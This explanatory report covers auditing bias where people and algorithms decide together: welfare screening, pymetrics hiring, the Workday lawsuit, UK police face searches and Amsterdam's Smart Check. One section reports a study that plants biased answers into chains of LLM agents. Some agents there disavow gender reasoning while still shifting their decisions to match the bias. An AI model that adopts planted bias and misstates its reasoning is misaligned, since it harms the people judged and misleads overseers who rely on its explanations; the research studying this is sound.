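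Screeners who ignored the tool would also have seemed to resist its errors. But among calls that met the correct criteria for a mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool, so it probably did influence screeners. They could also hear the call and look up the family's records, which often contained the information missing from the score. They had learned to do this before the tool existed, and new staff might not do it as well.

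The fault did not affect scores at random, since a wrong zero changes a score only if the true value is not zero. Most of the errors were small. For calls that should have had a mandatory label, investigation rates rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. The rates did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. This comparison included calls that the fault had not affected, so it cannot show whether screeners caught errors equally often for Black and white families.

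### When a fair model makes decisions less fair

If operators follow a model's recommendations more often for one group than another, their decisions can become less fair even if the model treats both groups equally. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure fairness by whether deserving people in each group have the same chance of a favourable decision. Suppose a loan officer working alone approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from group A and 60% from group B, and a model recommends approving 70% of creditworthy applicants from each group. If the officer follows the model only for group B, the approval rates become 50% and 70%, and the gap grows from 10 to 20 percentage points.

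A model that recommended 55% for both groups would avoid this. Following it only for group A would give rates of 55% and 60%, and following it only for group B would give 50% and 55%. Ge and colleagues prove that a model can never widen the original gap, however unevenly people follow it, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Its own gap is no larger than the operator's.
- It is never less favourable than the operator to any type of applicant from the worse-off group.
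- It is never more favourable than the operator to any type of applicant from the better-off group.

An auditor can check these conditions before anyone uses the model if there are records of how operators decided without it. Meeting the conditions keeps the gap from widening but doesn't guarantee a fair result. If the operator is already perfectly fair, only a model that copies the operator's decisions meets them. Sometimes no model can meet them while also being fair by itself and more accurate than the operator.

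Ge and colleagues tested the idea on sentencing records from Virginia, where judges often overrode the state's risk tool. They estimated how each of 170 judges would have decided alone and when each would have followed advice. A model that was fair by itself improved fairness on average, but made decisions less fair for 14% of the judges. A model that met the three conditions made decisions less fair for only two judges, and by a negligible amount. These results come from simulations that assume judges would have followed a new tool in the same cases as the old one.

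### Could the operators have disagreed?

Before blaming operators for passing on a model's bias, an auditor should check whether they could reject its advice. EDPS cites four conditions for effective oversight: operators need a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, real authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting fair decisions.

Operators can have formal authority to overrule software but little practical ability to do so, as in Poland's public employment service. From 2014 to 2019, software there sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could officially change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In records of these decisions, advisers would have appeared to agree with the software, when they often kept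 its category because of their working conditions.

EDPS recommends regular external audits of four things:

- how far operators rely on the output without questioning it;
- whether they see it before or after making their own judgment;
- whether the screen is clear and leaves enough time and information to intervene;
- whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge the system.

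As an example of possible overreliance, it cites an audit that found Spanish police followed VioGén's risk ratings in 95% of cases. Such high agreement is a reason to investigate, but the Wisconsin trial shows why auditors also need to compare these decisions with ones made without the system's output.

### When the next decision-maker is another model

Some systems pass one AI model's decision to another, so the second model takes on part of an operator's role. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, adapt the planted-error method to these systems. They run a group of AI agents normally, then again with one or more agents' answers replaced by biased ones, and compare the other agents' decisions.

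The researchers used groups of five agents, all running the same language model, to predict people's income, reoffending or return to hospital. They planted an answer that was always "yes" for men and "no" for women, with a stereotype as the reason. They measured how many later decisions changed and whether the changes followed the planted bias. They also repeated the normal runs, because some models change their answers without any interference.

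When each agent passed its answer to the next in a chain, one biased answer widened the gap between women's and men's true positive rates by up to 70 percentage points. When every agent saw all the others' answers, the largest increase was 25 points, even with four of the five answers replaced. But the agents that saw all the answers decided by majority vote, while the last agent in the chain decided alone, so the difference may come partly from the voting.

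Fairness measures missed some of the effects. In a chain of agents running Google's Gemma-4-12B, a biased answer changed up to 20% of final decisions but barely moved the gap between women and men, because the changes affected both groups similarly or cancelled out. Chataigner and colleagues therefore recommend checking individual decisions as well as group totals.

The agents' explanations were not a reliable check either. Some agents running Qwen3-8B, the model that most readily adopted the planted bias, explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still changed their answers to match the bias. They dismissed evidence, such as a woman's education or investment gains, that they had earlier accepted as sufficient. The planted bias was unusually blunt, and real systems often give agents different tasks, so these figures may not apply to a hiring system in which one model summarises CVs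 and another ranks them.

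## Why did one analysis clear a hiring tool and another find racial disparities?

Pymetrics sold employers software that screened job applicants by how they played online games. When the company's researchers pooled its recommendations for all employers, they found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Independent researchers later analysed each job separately and found that about one in ten had such a gap, which disadvantaged Black applicants. When they pooled the data, they got the same result as the company, so the disagreement comes from the method rather than a calculation error.

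### From games to a recommendation

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain how the system worked. An employer sent its applicants to the pymetrics platform, where they played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. Pymetrics built a model for a role by training it to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and those above 0.5 got a "recommend". On average, 58% of a position's applicants got one.

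The model did not use CVs, so it could not use a candidate's name or university. But it favoured candidates who played the games in a similar way to current staff. If most staff came from one group, and that group tended to play differently from others, the model could favour that group without any information about race. Pymetrics aimed to remove such bias from every model before release.

Christo Wilson and colleagues checked seven of the models in a 2021 study that pymetrics funded. They found that pymetrics had constrained all seven during training to avoid adverse impact, the US term for a gap in selection rates large enough to suggest discrimination. Two of the study's co-authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also worked on the company's own analysis. The study examined how pymetrics built the models but did not examine what happened to applicants afterwards. A model can treat groups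 equally in testing and still produce a disparity if later applicants play the assessment games differently from the people in the test data. Nobody has established whether this happened at pymetrics.

The company's own analysis, which Sara Kassir and colleagues published in 2023, covered real applicants. It compared selection rates for many demographic groups, but only across all positions and employers combined.

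### One job at a time

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data and was allowed to have confidential company information removed from the paper, but it could not veto the findings.

The researchers counted adverse impact only where a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction because they were testing hundreds of positions, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

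| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

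Every pooled ratio comfortably passes the four-fifths rule because pooling hides the disparities in particular jobs. Analyzing each job separately is the better test of whether applicants faced a disparity, because people apply for specific jobs and US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job.

The figures in the table's last two columns use the correction. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136 (17.6%). Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

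The 82 positions make up 10.6% of those analysed but received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications, an average of about 490 each. One likely reason is that gaps are easier to confirm where many people applied, so the test may have missed disparities in positions with fewer applicants. Fewer than 82 models may be faulty, because pymetrics used only 555 models for all 1,746 positions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants were affected, but in the paper that figure is the share of Black applicants' applications. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-recommended racial group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For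 Asian applicants, who applied in much larger numbers, the figure is 29,320.

After correction, 17% of the 48 computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3% of the 64 sales positions. This comparison excludes more than half of the positions in the data because they had no occupation code.

Testing gender alone would have revealed very little, since less than 1% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men. These percentages are higher than the one for Black applicants as a whole partly because each group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate. Splitting racial groups by gender creates more and smaller groups, which is likely to raise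 that highest rate.

### Rejected by every employer

Suppose 100 people apply to the same two employers, and each employer rejects 40 of them. If the decisions are unrelated, about 16 people will be rejected twice. If both employers use the same model, the same 40 people will be rejected twice. Each employer's records show 40 rejections either way, so an audit of one employer can't distinguish the two cases. The auditor needs to follow the same people from one employer to another, which Bommasani and colleagues could do because pymetrics gave every applicant a unique ID.

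The researchers call it systemic rejection when someone gets no recommendation from any position they apply to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were systemically rejected. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average across all applications, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were systemically rejected, whereas the same calculation predicts about one person in 6,000. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. But the researchers also used a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, and systemic rejection was more common than expected for every number of applications.

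The system's design helps explain why. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at several companies. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer. Someone who applied with the same stored results to two employers that shared a model would get the same score from both, although few people in the data did so.

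Some of the excess could have arisen because a few applicants were unsuited to the jobs they wanted. Even employers with entirely separate methods would tend to reject such applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics results with an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every employer turned down was close to what independent decisions would produce, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be equally appealing. Their experiment therefore had no consistently weak candidates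 for every employer to reject, while there may have been some among the real people who played the pymetrics games.

A simulation provides better evidence about what applicants could do. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its models, producing results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers next limited each person to models that had assessed applicants with overlapping job searches, about 145 models on average. Applicants then had to try 25 models to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation would still only have put them in the pool that a recruiter might consider.

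In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that sharing an algorithm does not shut more people out of work. If two employers each have one vacancy and rank candidates identically, one hires the top candidate and the other hires the runner-up. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not employers share an algorithm. Letting more people past an initial screen also does not create more jobs.

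This is a good reason not to treat the 4% as a measure of added unemployment. But even if total unemployment doesn't rise, when the games misjudge someone, a shared system repeats the mistake at one employer after another. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment itself reduces a person's chances of an interview. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect. In the pymetrics study, for example, one vendor's records covered 156 employers.

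### How far the findings reach

Only 40% of applicants stated their race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals of affected people to be too low, since they could not count those who did not answer. The missing answers could also have distorted the selection rates in either direction. The study applies a US standard to applicants from around the world. Only 16% said they lived in the United States, and the country was unknown for 54%.

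Pymetrics recommended the 0.5 threshold for analysis, but some clients saw three or five categories instead of two. Bommasani and colleagues argue that extra divisions among recommended applicants do not affect their results, which concern applicants who were not recommended. But an employer who interviewed only the top category would in practice have used a higher threshold, and the impact ratio at that threshold could have been better or worse.

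The data also contain no final hiring decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. This assumption is reasonable for positions with the most applicants but less certain for those with few. They cite research on smaller applicant pools in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still had an 18% to 31% chance of reaching the shortlist. Recruiters may also have increased or reduced the disparity when choosing among the recommended applicants.

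The study has no evidence of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so it cannot show that the disparities were unjustified, or that pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller disparities. Adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation in the US, but it does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law. The records end in 2022, and game-based screening may differ from the CV screening many employers use now.

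### What could the Workday case disclose?

Bommasani and colleagues depended on a vendor that agreed to share its data. Lawsuits can compel disclosure, and the most closely watched is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his claim that employers with Workday's AI tools rejected every one of his applications, of which there were more than 100. The case now covers alleged discrimination by race, age, disability and sex. Workday denies the allegations, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

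In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants.

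Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed the classes and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those people. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

The court has already made a distinction similar to the one between model bias and operator-induced bias. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the age group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features. It excludes anyone screened solely on criteria the employer chose, because Workday then plays no greater role than the maker of a spreadsheet. To apply this distinction, the plaintiffs need to know which employers switched on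 which features, and the court has told both sides to plan how Workday will produce part of that information.

Workday's own bias tests will probably stay secret. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that lawyer–client confidentiality covered them, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to have lawyers direct their tests to get the same protection. If many do, outsiders will learn less from companies' tests. Workday does have to hand over demographic records about its own workforce, which are relevant because it hires its staff with the same tools.

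The most useful evidence is the applicant data, which Workday does not have to produce because its customers own and control it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that they may have to provide it under subpoena instead. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs have obtained so far contains no ages, so their expert could not analyse the age claim.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. People who join such a lawsuit are likely to have had mostly rejections, so we cannot tell from their accounts whether the tools widened a gap between groups. Selection rates by group from both sets of employers would be far more informative, though employers that enabled the AI may also differ in other ways.

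Even those rates would not reveal systemic rejection. The plaintiffs have said they do not need applicants' names, and each employer's data is in a separate account. Unless the records share some other identifier, an expert could measure disparities at each employer but could not tell whether they were all rejecting the same people.

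## Did human checking correct the bias in UK police face searches?

A test commissioned by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, found that the police's algorithm wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than white people. The Home Office replied that trained staff check every match. Inspectors have since found that some investigators checked too little, but neither the test nor the reported inspection findings show whether checking narrows the racial gap. The pymetrics researchers similarly knew what the software had recommended but not what recruiters then did.

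### From a photograph to a suspect

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. Forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test describes a "retrospective" search, which police run after an incident, unlike live recognition of people passing a camera. It works like this:

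1. Police obtain a picture of an unknown person, for example from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. This is the probe image.
2. The algorithm, made by a company called Cognitec, compares the probe with the custody images and scores each one for similarity.
3. It returns a list of candidates with the most similar first, leaving out any that score below the threshold.
4. A trained operator looks at the candidates and decides whether any of them is the person in the probe.
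5. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence before acting.

Under police policy, a match is intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and not evidence.

A false match directly affects someone in the database who looks like the person in the probe image and may become a suspect. The person in the probe image stays unidentified. Police take custody images on arrest, so some of the people exposed were never convicted of anything. Others should not be in the database at all. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found custody images that forces should have deleted.

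### What the laboratory measured

For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The reference database contained about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. It held another photograph of the person being searched for in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where anyone the algorithm returned was a false match.

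With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns a list when the right person is not in the database, and every face on that list is wrong. The table shows the results at different thresholds. The false positive rate is the share of searches for someone not in the database that still returned a candidate.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
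|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The figure of 0.80 for Black people as a group combines very different figures for women and men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

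The racial gap at 0.80 is far too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The rate for white people is so low that it probably reflects a single false match. Claims that the algorithm wrongly matches Black women almost 100 times as often as white women therefore depend on very few errors among white women. At 0.75, where there were more errors to count, the rate for Black women was 12 times that for white women (38.5% against 3.2%).

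A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches but made the algorithm miss more people who were in the database. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83%. A missed match does not harm a suspect, but it can harm a victim of crime or the family of a missing person whom police are trying to identify.

The photographs were also better than many that police use. They were in focus, and in 28 cases where a result looked odd, the testers could mark the position of the eyes by hand. By contrast, Bot Mutiny reports that some police users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces.

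### Whose faces do police search for?

Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so who is at risk depends partly on whom police are looking for. To estimate this effect, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. The table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70.

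| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

When the laboratory gave all six groups equal numbers of probes, Black women made up 37% of false top candidates and white men 4%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probes can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. That is true of the totals, but Black women's share of false candidates is still about nine times their share of arrests. The arrests are themselves an uneven baseline, since Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales and about 10% of these arrests.

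False positive rates could follow a different pattern in the real database. If its 19 million images had the same mix as the arrests, it would contain about 190,000 images of Black women and 13 million of white men, compared with about 30,000 of each in the test. More images mean more lookalikes, so at any threshold the false positive rates are probably higher for everyone than in the test. But the number of white male lookalikes would grow most, so the racial gap may be proportionally smaller.

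### The threshold that police reversed

Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public learned of them. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

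Those figures do not measure how many useful leads the police lost. Out of every 100 searches, 42 stopped returning a candidate. Some of those 42 would have returned the right person, and others only innocent people. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7 true matches in every 100. The loss could well have been greater with blurry CCTV images, because a poor picture of the right person gets a lower score. Police could have settled the question by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting the right and wrong candidates, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count.

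A threshold of 0.85 may also have offered a compromise. In the test, it still found 97.4% of true matches and cut the false positive rate for Black people from 5.5% to 0.6%.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the government's summary, the police's threshold found over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower found that many. If the summary's figure comes from those results, the police were using a threshold at which the racial gap was large, although the summary describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

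More recent figures also suggest that the strict threshold did not return. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026. It reports that 74% of them returned at least one possible match, which is much closer to the earlier 56% than to 14%.

### Can trained checking remove the disparity?

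The Home Office responded to the test by saying that the algorithm makes no decisions. A trained user and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match. In its summary, the government says these safeguards "have always been in place" and that the police are confident they protect the public from the bias. The laboratory could not confirm this because it tested only the algorithm, not the operators' checks.

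Human checking can protect many people without making the system fairer between groups. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women and 1,000 white women who are not in the database, using a threshold of 0.80. At the laboratory's rates, the algorithm returns false candidates in about 99 of the searches for Black women and 1 of those for white women. If officers reject 95% of the false candidates from each group, about 5 Black women and almost no white women remain under suspicion. The number of people harmed falls by 95%, but the ratio between the groups stays the same. To remove the disparity, officers would have to be far better at spotting false matches of Black women than of white women.

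There are reasons to expect that human checking did not correct the bias. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own. The software also makes the task harder by picking out the most similar faces from millions, so an operator has to compare the probe image with lookalikes. And the experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume that people will reliably catch a system's errors.

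### What the inspectors found

The government asked HMICFRS to inspect how police use these retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, it found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

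These findings undermine the Home Office's reply, because a rule that officers must look for other evidence doesn't protect people when an officer treats the match itself as that evidence. But the reported findings refer only to "some investigators" and "a small number of cases", without giving error rates or breaking the failures down by ethnic group, so we can't tell from them whether officers were more careless with matches of Black people. Even if officers were equally careless with everyone, more Black and Asian people would suffer, because the algorithm wrongly suggests more of them as matches.

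Poor records may make it hard to tell whether human checking corrected the bias. CaraComp lists incomplete logs among the inspectors' findings, and Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told reporters that people could become suspects without learning why. Without records of what operators saw and decided, nobody can calculate how often officers accept false matches for each demographic group.

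The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, has also audited police forces. In August 2025, it gave South Wales and Gwent police a high level of assurance about how they governed face recognition (ICO, 2025). It explained that its audits concentrate on governance and the use of personal information, and do not assess the technology in detail. The ICO did not then know about the bias in the national database's algorithm, although police chiefs had known for 11 months. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

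Later audits were less reassuring. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) covers audits of Leicestershire, where the regulator examined retrospective searches, and Essex, which had paused its live cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the regulator's wider report of August 2026, which found mixed results across the forces it audited. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator audited five forces and that they complied less well in retrospective searches than in live ones. That is worrying because retrospective searches are the ones that use the biased algorithm, but compliance with data protection law is weak evidence of whether an operator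 can tell two faces apart.

The evidence on the algorithm is therefore strong, but the evidence on the threshold is partial because the police have kept the setting secret. Failures by officers are documented, but neither the laboratory's tests nor the reported findings of the inspectorate and the regulator include officers' error rates by ethnic group. To measure those rates, an auditor would need to have officers judge probes and candidates whose identities the auditor already knows.

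### Wrongful arrests

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This is weak evidence that none happened, because forces would have to recognise the mistake, trace it to the search and report it. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. In a case involving live cameras, the anti-knife-crime activist Shaun Thompson says that officers in London detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, although they did not arrest him.

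Wrongful arrests after face searches are well documented in the United States. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. Police then put his photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out. In 2023, the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, again after a face search and a photo line-up.

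In both cases, a person had apparently confirmed the software's suggestion. But the software had chosen Williams because he looked like the thief, so someone asked to pick out the thief from photographs was likely to choose him too. The same weakness affects a British investigator who looks at two pictures that an operator has already declared a match. A useful check needs evidence other than the face, such as where the person was at the time. Detroit's police agreed in a 2024 settlement with Williams not to arrest people solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly follows one.

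The American cases show that human checks can fail completely, but they don't show how often checks fail. The cases became known through individual complaints and lawsuits, and nobody has a full count of the searches police ran. Police procedures also differ between the two countries, so the cases cannot provide an error rate for British officers.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it with the same volunteers' photographs. Its scores use a different scale. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981, it put the right person first in all 3,513 searches where that person was in the database and returned no false matches when the person was not, so there was no difference between groups.

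The improvement comes from more than a well-chosen threshold. When the laboratory lowered the threshold to 2010, so that 5% of searches for people not in the database returned someone, the only significant differences were by age. People aged 21 to 29 had a false positive rate of 8.2%, compared with 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. The Cognitec algorithm had a large racial gap even at a setting where its overall false positive rate was lower, at 2.7%.

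At a very high threshold of 7727, the new algorithm also missed some groups more than others. It found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, whereas the old algorithm had found Black men least often. As with the speech recognisers, the groups at risk changed with the model.

The system could still have faults despite its perfect score on this test, because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If a fault affected one Black woman in 50, there would be about a 30% chance that it affected none of the 60. Narrower groups are even harder to test. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists article on a leading algorithm that wrongly matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The laboratory used three broad ethnic categories, which could not reveal a gap like that. As with the first test, the reference database was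 about a hundredth of the size of the real one, and the study left out the operators.

In December 2025, the Home Office planned to try the new algorithm in police work early in 2026 and expected to start using it operationally that year. The inspectors found in November 2026 that bias remained, which suggests that the old algorithm was still in use during at least part of their inspection.

The new algorithm could also revive the dispute over thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images. If many blurry images of the right person score below 3052, forces will have a reason to ask for a lower threshold, which would be outside the range in which the algorithm made no mistakes.

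## Can a model be repaired after an audit finds bias?

The Home Office responded to a biased algorithm by buying another, but Amsterdam tried to repair its own. The city had built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and the city's tests showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. Staff adjusted the training data until the gap almost disappeared. When they tried the repaired model on new applicants, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often instead, and the city abandoned it.

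The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project and published their findings in June 2025.

### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article carried by the Pulitzer Center. The city planned for Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, and wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

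The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with obvious proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

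The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but after six months the members refused to continue. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024) describes the council's contribution as "valuable input", which leaves out its main advice.

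A hypothetical example supports the council's point about proportion. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, it would catch 24 of them and wrongly flag 97 others, so about four in five flags would be wrong. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, but that meant investigators would pursue people who had done nothing dishonest.

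### A repair that seemed to work

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. It judged fairness by the false positive share, which, unlike the false positive rate, counts wrong flags as a share of everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

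| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the false positive share as its measure in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But equalizing that share can still leave people who do not warrant investigation more likely to be flagged in one group than in another. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not warrant investigation. If a repair had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the groups would have been equal on the city's measure, but a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

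The city corrected the model by reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. Each case's weight is usually

(cases expected if group and label were unrelated) / (actual cases)

Suppose the training data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western one, and past investigators labelled 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants "investigation-worthy". If nationality and the label were unrelated, each group would have 50 applicants with the label. Each non-Western applicant with the label therefore counts as 50/60, or 0.83, of a case, and each one without it counts as 50/40, or 1.25. The weights for Western applicants are the reverse. Both groups now have the same weighted share of positive labels, so the model is less likely to associate nationality with the label.

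Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, but only for nationality. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, measured by the false positive share.

| Stage | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model before the pilot | About equal | Men, as before |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

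The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Reweighting nearly closed that gap. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

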